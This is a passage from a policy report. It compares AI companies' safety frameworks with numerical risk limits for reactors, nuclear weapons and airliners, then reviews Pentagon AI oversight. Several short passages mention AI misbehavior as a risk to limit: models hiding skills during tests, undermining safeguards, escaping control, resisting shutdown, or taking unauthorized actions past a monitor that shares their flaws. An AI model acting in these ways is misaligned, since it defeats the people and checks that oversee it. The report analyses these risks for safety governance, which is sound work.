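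An appendix to Anthropic's policy sets out when the company would still delay a model. In the appendix, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the automated-research threshold.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
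| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table has no row for a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, the situation Anthropic cited as its reason for rewriting the policy. Such a race is also likely. Chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in November that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (reported in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). With competitors that close, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence of a lead, and one careless company is enough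 to cancel the commitment in the second row.

Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but it does not promise to. Since April, its policy has made clear that it may, and the company used that freedom this fall to postpone a training run.

### OpenAI's two levels

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This threshold is much higher than the one in California's law.

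OpenAI's framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is rated High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open new ones. For example, a model reaches High in self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024.

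Before OpenAI deploys a model rated High, its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model rated Critical needs such safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides with oversight from a board committee.

The framework sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently minimize," just as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sets none for "acceptable levels." Cutting the chance of severe harm from one in 100 to one in 1,000 would be a large improvement, but the framework gives no way to tell whether it would be enough.

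OpenAI's framework is also weaker on misbehavior than on misuse. It puts abilities such as hiding skills during tests and undermining safeguards into what it calls research categories. OpenAI studies these abilities, but reaching a particular level in one doesn't automatically trigger safeguards.

OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other company's. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's old footnote, but OpenAI itself decides what counts as a meaningful increase.

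Both companies now also have separate documents on legal obligations. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026.

In November 2026, OpenAI described a further change in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now uses safety cases, and reviews a model before it moves from research to internal use and again before release. Safety cases are better than waiting for a test to reveal a danger, because missing evidence counts against release. But a safety case can't determine how much risk is acceptable.

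### Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft

Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further protection. In September 2025, the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework added a level for harmful manipulation and gave more attention to models that might resist attempts to direct, change or shut them down. DeepMind reviews a safety case before the public launch of a model that reaches a relevant level, and before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. The case must show that the company has reduced risks to "manageable levels", another phrase without a number. In the previous version, DeepMind described its protections as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on what other companies did.

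xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did publish numbers. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 makes deployment conditional on two test results. The model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. It must also lie in fewer than half of the cases in MASK, a test that puts models under pressure to contradict what they otherwise treat as true.

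These are real acceptance criteria because testing can show that a model fails them. They are also lenient, since a model that lied in 49% of the MASK cases would pass. If a model answered 5% of dangerous requests and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Repeated attempts at the same question are not fully independent, but a determined person would also rephrase it.

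MASK deliberately provokes lies, so a model's dishonesty rate on the test doesn't measure how often it lies in ordinary use. xAI's figures limit scores on particular tests, and nobody knows how much real-world harm a model with a passing score could cause. The figures are still more useful to a critic than the phrase "sufficiently minimize", because anyone can argue that a limit of one half is too high and propose one tenth.

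In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), a model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules to complete it.

Microsoft's draft comes close to the reverse of a speed-first clause. If an agent must finish a payroll run by midnight but lacks permission to open a file it needs, the payroll should be late under the draft. Engineers could test for this by giving agents tasks that they can complete only by breaking a rule. The draft sets rules for a model's behavior but doesn't state how often a model may break them before Microsoft withdraws the model. Microsoft wasn't yet using the draft in training, and plans for a revised version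 to guide development from 2027.

### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 by Stelling, Murray and colleagues of the nonprofit SaferAI, graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria cover identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process.

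The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could improve considerably by copying one another. Almost none of them defined a quantitative risk tolerance, specified the model capabilities at which they would pause development, or searched systematically for unknown risks, and these were among the largest gaps.

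A company with a low score isn't necessarily careless, because the researchers graded documents, and a firm may do more than it writes down. The benchmark is also demanding for an industry with no past catastrophes to count. Imprecise risk estimates are therefore more excusable than a missing risk tolerance, since a company can decide how much risk it would accept before it knows how much it is taking.

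The grades also predate this year's changes. Anthropic has since dropped its pause commitment, which would probably lower its score, and added risk reports, which would probably raise it.

### When companies measure themselves against each other

Marginal-risk reasoning works best for misuse. Someone planning a cyberattack needs only one helpful model. If one company has released a model with no safeguards, the attacker can use that, and strict filters on a second company's model of similar ability will prevent little harm. If the second company loosened its filters, it might truthfully say it had added almost nothing to the danger.

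The risks of misbehavior add up across companies, because one company's agents escaping control doesn't make another company's agents any less likely to do the same.

Suppose five companies each run an independent 1% chance per year that their AI causes a disaster through misbehavior. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is then 4.9%. If one company cuts its testing to release sooner and its own risk doubles to 2%, the combined chance rises to 5.9%, and the company might argue that an extra percentage point isn't a meaningful increase. If the other four then relax their testing to match, the combined chance reaches 9.6%. Those four can say they are no riskier than a competitor, and the first can say it made only a small difference. If each company had an absolute limit of 1%, all five would have exceeded it.

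In this example, the total falls from 9.6% to 8.7% if one of the five companies goes back to 1% while the rest stay at 2%, even though the companies reply that acting alone does not lower the total.

But their argument becomes stronger if the careful company has to stop altogether. Suppose its customers move to the other four companies, and each becomes a quarter riskier because its AI is doing a quarter more work. The total risk returns to 9.6%, so the pause has made the world slightly less safe than careful operation would have. This assumes that risk grows with use. If most of the danger comes from what companies do with their strongest models internally, customers switching suppliers will matter much less.

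In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, regardless of what others do. But he said that common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress required coordination across the industry, some of which would need government support because of legal obstacles.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), however, he argues that a company acting alone can change what its competitors do. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He calls such effects "very strong". If he is right, a safety measure that one company adopts may reduce risk at several.

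The two claims are compatible if only the less burdensome practices spread. Competitors might copy a new kind of report within months, but would probably respond to a long pause by taking the pausing company's customers. The collective action problem is therefore a serious argument against promising to stop alone, but a much weaker one against publishing a limit. A company could publish a limit on how often its models may take unauthorized actions, report when they exceed it, and still reserve the right to continue if its competitors were worse.

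## How nuclear and aviation regulators set and use risk limits

Regulators of nuclear reactors and airliners have published numerical limits on risk for decades, and the US military has set them for accidental nuclear explosions. Each limit began as a judgment about how much danger people would accept, usually based on a comparison with dangers they already faced. Developers must take the reactor and aircraft limits seriously because an outside body can refuse a license or keep a machine from running. Even so, some designs that met the limits in engineers' calculations later killed people.

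### US reactors and the 0.1% rule

In 1956, the Atomic Energy Commission, which then oversaw US reactors, told Congress that the probability of dangerous accidents had to come down to "an acceptable minimum", but gave no figure. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2025, traces the 30 years it took to define that minimum in numbers.

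Early regulators had no way to calculate the probability of a reactor accident. They assumed that severe accidents would happen, and required backup systems, strong containment buildings and distance from towns. A 1975 study provided the first method for estimating the risk. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission urged the NRC to explain its approach to safety, and in 1986 the agency adopted two numerical objectives:

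- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

A method that the NRC endorsed in 2020 for new types of reactor converts these percentages into yearly risks of 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for cancer. These figures imply that Americans have a yearly risk of about 1 in 2,000 of dying in an accident and 1 in 500 of dying of cancer.

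The NRC chose 0.1% as a matter of judgment, and many people in the industry wanted 1%. The NRC thought 0.1% was low enough that people living near the plant would have no special reason to worry about it, but it didn't claim that a slightly higher risk would be significant.

Engineers can't design a pump directly from a cancer rate, so the NRC also uses limits on how often accidents happen. Damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. A large early release, meaning a major escape of radioactivity before people nearby can evacuate, should happen less than once in 100,000 years. NRC staff derived the release limit from the goal for prompt deaths. A plant at the core-damage limit would also meet the release limit if its containment building failed in at most one in ten core-damage accidents. If 100 reactors all ran at the core-damage limit, the country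 could expect about one core-damage accident per century.

In 1986, the NRC also proposed that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it didn't define "large", and the limit never became usable. Its staff worked on a definition until 1993, when they concluded that any definition would make the limit far stricter than the health goals it was supposed to serve, and the commission let them stop.

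The goals also leave out contaminated land. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan forced more than 100,000 people from their homes, but radiation caused no prompt deaths, so a similar accident would add little to the risk measured under the goal for prompt deaths. In 2012, NRC staff gave the commission the option of exploring a separate policy on property damage, but the commission chose to update its cost-benefit guidance instead.

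The policy statement on safety goals "was not a regulation", as NRC staff put it, although it influenced later regulations. The legal test for a license is "adequate protection" of the public, which the agency normally presumes if a plant follows its rules. The agency uses the safety goals to judge whether those rules are strict enough for reactors in general.

### Britain's three bands and the origin of ALARP

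British regulators published their limits after a public inquiry into a planned reactor, Sizewell B. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) issue guidelines on tolerable risk, and argued that it should base them on public opinion. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992.

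HSE distinguishes between tolerating a risk and accepting it. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit and expect somebody to control it and keep reducing it. They accept a risk when they are willing to take it more or less as it is. HSE therefore sorts risks into three bands: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable.

| Yearly risk of death | Meaning in the British scheme |
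|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that any large group of workers should bear |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that a large industrial plant should impose on any member of the public |
| 1 in 100,000 | The benchmark for the public around new nuclear stations |
| 1 in 1 million | About where broadly acceptable risk begins |

The limit for workers matches the risk in the most dangerous ordinary jobs, such as mining at the coal face. HSE set the limit for the public ten times lower, and noted that it happened to equal the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. The American goal for prompt deaths is 200 times lower than this public limit, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the British limit is a maximum for the most exposed person and the American goal is a target for the average neighbor. British operators must also reduce the risk well below the limit if they reasonably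 can.

The ALARP duty goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when an unsupported roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal's ruling established the test of gross disproportion, under which time and trouble are weighed against the risk as well as money. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's October 2025 guide for its inspectors, still relies on that ruling.

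No court has set the ratio of cost to benefit that counts as "gross" disproportion. At the Sizewell inquiry, a former head of HSE suggested that operators should spend up to three times the value of the benefit to protect workers. For the public, the suggested multiple was about two for low risks and ten for higher ones.

If an upgrade cut the yearly chance of a £1 billion accident from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 over a reactor's remaining 40 years, the expected saving would be £2 million. The operator would have to make the upgrade if it cost up to £4 million at a multiple of two, or up to £20 million at a multiple of ten. ONR treats such calculations only as support for an engineering argument, and it does not consider whether the operator can afford the work.

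If an aging plant's risk is still unacceptable after its operator has done everything reasonably practicable, ONR expects it to stop operating unless there is no safer alternative. JSP 936, the British rulebook for military AI, has no such limit.

Inspectors work with nine numerical targets, each with an upper level that new plants should not exceed and a lower objective they should aim for. Developers design to these figures. For example, the design objectives in EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results*, part of the safety submission for the UK EPR reactor, correspond to the lower figures.

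### One in a billion for nuclear weapons

In a 1957 report, staff at Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, tried to determine an acceptable risk of accidental nuclear explosions. They assumed it would be acceptable for such explosions to kill as many Americans in an average year as hurricanes, tornadoes, earthquakes and similar disasters. Hellman, in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, does not endorse that assumption. Natural disasters are a poor standard because governments control how many weapons they build and how they store them, but not how many earthquakes occur.

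Early limits were also vague about the period they covered. "One in a million" could refer to a nuclear weapon's whole life or to each year of it. The United States had about 30,000 nuclear weapons at the time. If the limit applied to each weapon's whole life, it would mean a 3% chance of an accidental explosion somewhere in the stockpile. If it applied to each year, the chance would be about 26% within ten years.

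In March 1968, Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon committee that dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission, set limits on the probability of a premature nuclear explosion. It must not exceed one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal storage and handling, or one in a million per accident in abnormal conditions, such as a fire or a plane crash. For 30,000 warheads, the limit for normal conditions allows a chance of about 1 in 33,000 that any of them will explode prematurely in those conditions during their lifetimes. Both limits apply only until the warhead receives the signal that prepares it for use.

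Verifying these limits directly would require crashing a million warheads, so designers rely on a few physical principles instead. They isolate the parts that set off the explosion from stray electricity, require an arming signal that an accident is unlikely to imitate, and include essential parts that stop working early in a fire. The argument for safety then depends on how a small number of components behave under heat and shock.

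The military's public standards for nuclear weapons state the aim but not the numerical risk limits. A DoD manual (2014) requires "positive measures" to prevent weapons involved in accidents from producing a nuclear yield. In August 2026, the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) renewed the government's policy on preventing unintended detonation and unauthorized use.

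No US warhead has accidentally caused a nuclear explosion. Rowan warns in *A Perfect Record* that the risk assessments behind this record are subjective, may neglect human error, and are mostly closed to the public. The record can't show that the risk is as low as one in a billion, because there would probably have been no such explosions even if the risk were far higher.

### One in a billion flight hours for aircraft

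Aviation regulators match the permitted frequency of a failure to its severity. The figures are in FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large airplanes:

| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
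| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the plane | 1 in 1 billion |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from British work on the Concorde supersonic airliner in the 1960s. Regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that a tenth of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems, so they set a target of less than one system-caused accident per 10 million hours. Adding up every possible hazard to check the total proved impractical, so they assumed that an airplane had at most 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the target, or one in a billion per flight hour.

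The International Federation of Airworthiness gives a slightly different account, in which systems were causing about four accidents per 10 million hours and regulators chose a target of one because they wanted flying to become safer. In both accounts, the famous number depends on a round guess that systems can bring down a plane in 100 ways.

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years will fly 90 million hours in total. A failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 9% chance of occurring in that time. If all 100 conditions were at the limit, the fleet would have nine catastrophic failures on average. Manufacturers have to do better than the limit on most conditions for the fleet to be as safe as passengers expect.

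An airplane design has to do more than meet the number. The regulation requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which the FAA explains as meaning they are not expected to occur in the entire life of all airplanes of that type. The regulation also forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe. Engineers generally have to assume that any one part will break, however reliable it is, and show that the result would not be catastrophic.

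That rule also makes it possible to calculate such a low number. Suppose a part fails once in 100,000 flight hours, and its failure is catastrophic only if a backup has already failed unnoticed. If the backup is broken at most one ten-thousandth of the time, the probability of a catastrophe is at most one in a billion per flight hour. This calculation doesn't require a billion hours of test flights, but it is valid only if the failures are independent.

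The agency does not assign software a failure rate. As in the US military's safety standard, the severity of a possible malfunction determines how rigorously developers must specify, check and test the code. The agency accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible.

### What makes the numbers bind

A British nuclear operator needs a license before it starts building. Under the license, inspectors can require the operator to get their consent for particular steps. HSE described one such step, restarting a reactor after each periodic shutdown. The operator writes the safety case and bears legal responsibility, but it can't build or operate the plant until the regulator finds the case adequate. At Anthropic, by contrast, the chief executive and another employee decide whether the company's own case is adequate.

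British law also protected the regulator from pressure. The commission that supervised HSE included people from industry, but it could not legally instruct HSE in any particular licensing case.

Regulators keep checking risk estimates against events. British operators had to log and report every unauthorized release of radioactivity, however small. In aviation, the FAA warns that a calculated failure probability of one in a billion is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. The agency can ground a type of aircraft that proves unsafe.

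The American reactor goals influence decisions less directly. If a plant's estimated core-damage frequency is above one in 10,000 a year, the NRC expects its operator to propose only changes that do not raise it. The agency can order improvements beyond what adequate protection requires, but only if they add substantially to safety and justify their cost.

Binding rules still need enforcement. The Union of Concerned Scientists complained that nearly four dozen reactors then operating had never met fire protection rules that the NRC adopted in 1981. A plant can be less safe than its risk model indicates if the model assumes working fire barriers that the plant doesn't have.

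### Designs that passed on paper

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing had added flight-control software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down. The software relied on one sensor at a time to measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control.

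Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as major, not catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would notice and counter it within seconds. The regulator allows major failures about 10,000 times as often as catastrophic ones, and its rule that no single failure may be catastrophic doesn't apply to them. The design could therefore pass even though one faulty sensor could start the sequence that destroyed the plane.

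Boeing applied the wrong limit because it misjudged how pilots would respond, not because the limit of one in a billion was too loose. FAA guidance still allows that mistake. The agency considers it infeasible to put probabilities on crew errors, so analysts may assume that the crew responds correctly if a warning is recognizable and the workload isn't excessive. After the crashes, Congress told the FAA to emphasize documentation of how quickly pilots respond to failures, and the 2024 guidance does so. An AI developer that relies on a human reviewer to catch an agent's errors makes the same kind of assumption.

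The case also shows a regulator hesitating to act on its own risk estimate. In December 2018, the agency's analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had already warned pilots, and it let the planes fly while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came three months later. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the United States did so two days after that. The American ban lasted 20 months.

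The assumption that generators fail independently proved wrong at Fukushima. A tsunami flooded the plant and disabled most of its backup generators at once, and three reactor cores melted. Multiplying the failure rates of separate generators does not give the chance of losing them all if one wave can reach every one. In 1992, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) judged that very remote natural events should add very little to the calculated risk of a modern British nuclear station. That may well be right for a country with few severe earthquakes, but it was a judgment about what the calculation could leave out.

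Numerical limits are still useful despite both accidents. Boeing had to write down a severity rating and the reasons for it, so investigators could identify the exact step where its analysis went wrong.

### How the regimes treat urgency

British nuclear inspectors are not allowed to accept less safety to meet a national need. The Office for Nuclear Regulation lists "defence of the realm", cutting carbon emissions and "keeping the lights on" as factors that it has neither the authority nor the ability to weigh. When the Health and Safety Executive was the nuclear regulator, a minister could direct it in a specific matter, so politicians could still put urgency first, but they would have had to do so in their own name and without changing the engineers' estimate of the risk.

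ONR allows temporary increases in risk, for example while an operator repairs a safety system. It generally rejects the argument that a risk is acceptable just because it is brief, and expects the operator to monitor the plant and bring the risk down as quickly as is reasonably practicable. In US aviation, a manufacturer can similarly list equipment that may be out of order during a flight, along with precautions and, where the fault affects serious risks, a limit on how long the plane may fly that way. The Pentagon's waiver for autonomous weapons has no such time limit.

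In May 2025, President Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, and applications to keep existing ones running within a year. He argued that the agency had tried to protect Americans from remote risks without considering how that caution harmed the country. He also told the NRC to reconsider the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable", which is similar to ALARP.

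One reasonable argument for deadlines is that a slow review can keep a coal plant running longer, and coal smoke kills people too. In 1980, the NRC's advisers based their proposed limit on cancer deaths from nuclear plants partly on estimates of deaths from coal pollution. Deadlines also leave the agency free to reject applications. But reviewers who still have doubts when time runs out must either reject the application or approve it with questions unresolved, and President Trump had made clear that he wanted faster approvals. In June 2025, he also fired NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, which made the agency's independence less secure.

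The order did not itself rewrite the 1986 goals. The NRC history, published three months later, describes the policy statement as unchanged since it was issued. The push for faster reactor deployment therefore left a published standard in place, and the NRC could still refuse a license. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 sets no comparable numerical standard, and it lets a board waive requirements.

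An early American proposal for limits on nuclear weapon accidents allowed about ten times as many in wartime as in peacetime. Its drafters doubted that any limit based on peacetime safety made sense in a full-scale war, because enemy attacks would do far more damage than accidents.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

| Regime | Which event? | How often, and per what unit? | Who decides? | What follows? |
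|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor goals | Deaths near a plant, core damage, large early release | 0.1% of other risks; 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year | NRC | Changes to rules or plants, but no automatic shutdown |
| British nuclear limits | Death of a worker or member of the public | 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 per person per year | ONR | Urgent action, and closure if the risk is intolerable |
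| US nuclear weapons | Premature nuclear explosion | 1 in a billion per warhead lifetime; 1 in a million per accident | The military and the weapons agency | Not given in the 1968 criteria |
| Large airplanes | Catastrophic failure | 1 in a billion per flight hour for each failure condition | FAA | No approval of the design, or grounding |

All four give a frequency and a unit, which the AI texts almost always omit. Most of the AI texts name an event and a person who decides, but that person usually works for the organization that wants to use the system.

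Nuclear regulators had few past catastrophes to count when they set their risk goals, and the designers of nuclear weapons had none. Both groups chose how much risk to allow before they could measure it well, and then estimated it from the failure rates of parts. AI developers often cite a lack of past catastrophes as an objection to setting such limits. Ziosi and colleagues point to two recent proposals that adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation to the most capable AI systems, although they find that emerging AI safety practices often conflict with established risk management.

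Estimating total risk by adding up the risks of individual failures is much harder for AI, however. A plane has a fixed set of functions, so engineers can list what happens if the brakes or the rudder fail. A general-purpose model can write code, send messages and move money, and nobody has a complete list of the ways it could misbehave. Without that list, regulators couldn't divide a total risk among the possible failures as they did for Concorde.

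AI models also change faster. An aircraft maker that modifies an approved design must at least check whether the old safety assessment still applies, and it can usually trace which systems a change such as a new pump affects. But retraining a model can alter its behavior on tasks the developer didn't intend to change, so evidence about the old version may be a poor guide to the new one.

Identical copies raise another problem. HSE warned that a design fault is repeated in every identical component, and that even programmers working separately on the same problem sometimes make similar mistakes. Suppose an AI agent attempts an unauthorized action once in 10,000 tasks, and a second AI that monitors it misses one attempt in 1,000. If their failures are independent, an attempt gets through once in 10 million tasks. If the monitor has the same flaws as the agent and misses half of the attempts,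 one gets through every 20,000 tasks, 500 times as often. One advantage of copies is that a developer who finds a flaw can fix it in every copy with a single update.

Unlike a valve, an AI model may recognize a test and behave better during it, in which case its failure rate in testing would understate its failure rate in use. Regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them, which investigators exposed by measuring emissions on the road. People had written that deception into the code, whereas an AI model could develop the behavior in training without anybody intending it.

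Military urgency weakens the analogy least when the limit covers an outcome commanders never want. Passengers on a grounded airliner can usually take another flight, whereas troops without an air defense system may die, so a limit suited to airliners could be too strict for a weapon in combat. But Walske's criteria covered only unordered explosions before a warhead received its arming signal, and didn't slow down ordered attacks. An AI agent breaking into a friendly network is more like an unordered explosion than a missed target, and even a commander in a hurry wouldn't want it. The analogy is still imperfect because a warhead's safety devices barely delay a launch, while testing an AI agent thoroughly can take weeks.

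## Whether the military statements have changed decisions

A limit that constrains people leaves evidence behind, such as the grounding of the 737 MAX. If the military's safety rules for AI constrain anyone, there should be similar evidence:

- refusals to field a system
- delays while a system was fixed or tested again
- waivers, with written reasons
- staff and money for checking systems.

A strict rule might still produce few refusals, because a program manager who expects a refusal will usually fix the design or drop it before asking for approval. The armed forces also have good reason to keep some refusals secret, since a list of rejected weapons would interest an enemy. Staffing is harder to hide, and it limits how much an office can check.

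A policy that puts speed first should also leave evidence, such as waived requirements, shorter gaps between a model's release and its use, and contracts with fewer restrictions.

### The GAO audit

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 14, 2026 audit by Congress's watchdog, examines how the Pentagon carries out "Responsible AI", its program for making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The program is also meant to speed up adoption, on the theory that troops will use tools they trust. In 2022, the department turned its AI principles into a plan with 64 lines of effort.

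By April 2026, 29 of the 64 (45%) were unfinished (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). The division in charge of the program had filled three of its 10 authorized positions as of February. Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the Pentagon's AI office was restructuring (Bot Mutiny, *Pentagon Responsible AI*, 2026).

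The council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration could have eased. The council has resumed its meetings but has no charter. GAO recommended that the department write one and address the division's staffing, and the department agreed to both.

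GAO also surveyed 10 military services, agencies and commands about one AI project each. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, notes that the projects included target recognition. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main answers:

| Topic | Answers from the 10 projects |
|---|---|
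| Requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | Four had none |
| Operational risks | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it, three didn't know |

Some obstacles were practical. The Marine Corps reported that the program's tools weren't available on classified systems, and the Air Force reported that companies' proprietary models came with too little information about their data and algorithms.

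GAO warned that the 10 projects it reviewed can't represent the whole department, which had counted 378 uses of AI by February and thought the true number was higher. Even if GAO had chosen the projects at random, four in 10 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The audit examined whether offices had safeguards, not how often their AI failed.

The survey ended in August 2025, five months before Hegseth ranked delay as a greater danger than imperfect alignment, and the council stopped meeting while Biden was still president. In November 2024, the Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* found the AI office overdue on both its AI policy and a plan to carry out its adoption strategy. The safety program was therefore weak before Hegseth's strategy appeared, and his strategy can't have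 caused most of what GAO found.

The safety program had some effect. Nine of the 10 organizations had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps toward carrying out oversight.

### Cuts to the independent test office

The director of operational test and evaluation oversees the tests that the armed services run on their own weapons. Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the director also decides when a change to an autonomous weapon requires new tests.

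In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. In his memo, he projected savings of $300 million a year and promised a more lethal and efficient force. The office issued six rounds of layoff notices before a government funding measure paused them in November, and staffing later partly recovered.

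In a separate review, GAO found that the office had lost many of the staff who assess individual weapons programs. GAO warned that the office would struggle to oversee testing effectively if the shortage continued.

The services still test their weapons, including AI systems, but the cuts leave fewer people outside a program who can question its test plan or results. This matters most for AI systems that change often.

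These cuts, which also came before the January 2026 strategy, show that the department was already willing to give up some independent checking. But Hegseth justified them on grounds of efficiency and didn't mention how much AI misbehavior he would accept.

### What the speed measures have produced

Air University, an Air Force institution, quotes Hegseth as saying that the department now treats barriers to testing, data sharing and contracting as "operational risks". But the department has not published a list or count of the Barrier Removal Board's waivers, so it is unclear how many test requirements the board has waived, if any.

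Its effect also depends on what replaces a waived requirement. A unit that deploys an AI agent before finishing a six-week trial might limit the agent to read-only access until the trial is done, which could be a sensible trade. Law professor Jessica Tillipman told WashingtonExec (2026) that the strategy doesn't mention compensating controls of this kind.

The 30-day rule for new commercial models is just as hard to check. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's briefing for contractors, points out that the rule applies to future purchases. It should therefore appear first in new contracts. The department has published no record showing both when each model was released and when troops received it.

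The strategy also scheduled initial demonstrations of its seven lead projects for July 2026. The department has not shown publicly that the demonstrations met that date. A missed date would be evidence that a safety rule had worked only if testers had held a project back because of a fault, since projects also run late because of budgets, staffing or missing data.

Officials do describe faster work. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), a senior official in the AI office said that moving under Michael had let the office go "much more quickly". That move, in August 2025, is another change that predates the strategy. Drafting reports is also a poor test of the policy on risk,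 because someone can read a draft and correct it before it does any harm.

### Reviews and waivers for autonomous weapons

The department has not published how many autonomous weapons senior officials have approved or refused under Directive 3000.09, or how often the deputy secretary has waived their review. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the officials have refused some weapons, whether they have approved every one, or whether the deputy secretary has waived every review.

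In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, Congress required annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Lawmakers have also sought notice of individual waivers, which would let a committee question a waiver while the weapon was still new. But the committees don't have to publish what they receive, so the public may not see any of it.

### Anthropic's two limits

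The best-documented decision concerns Anthropic's limits on the military's use of its AI. The fullest account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The military began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms always prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

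These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts, and it had no technical means to enforce its terms or shut down a model once the military had deployed it.

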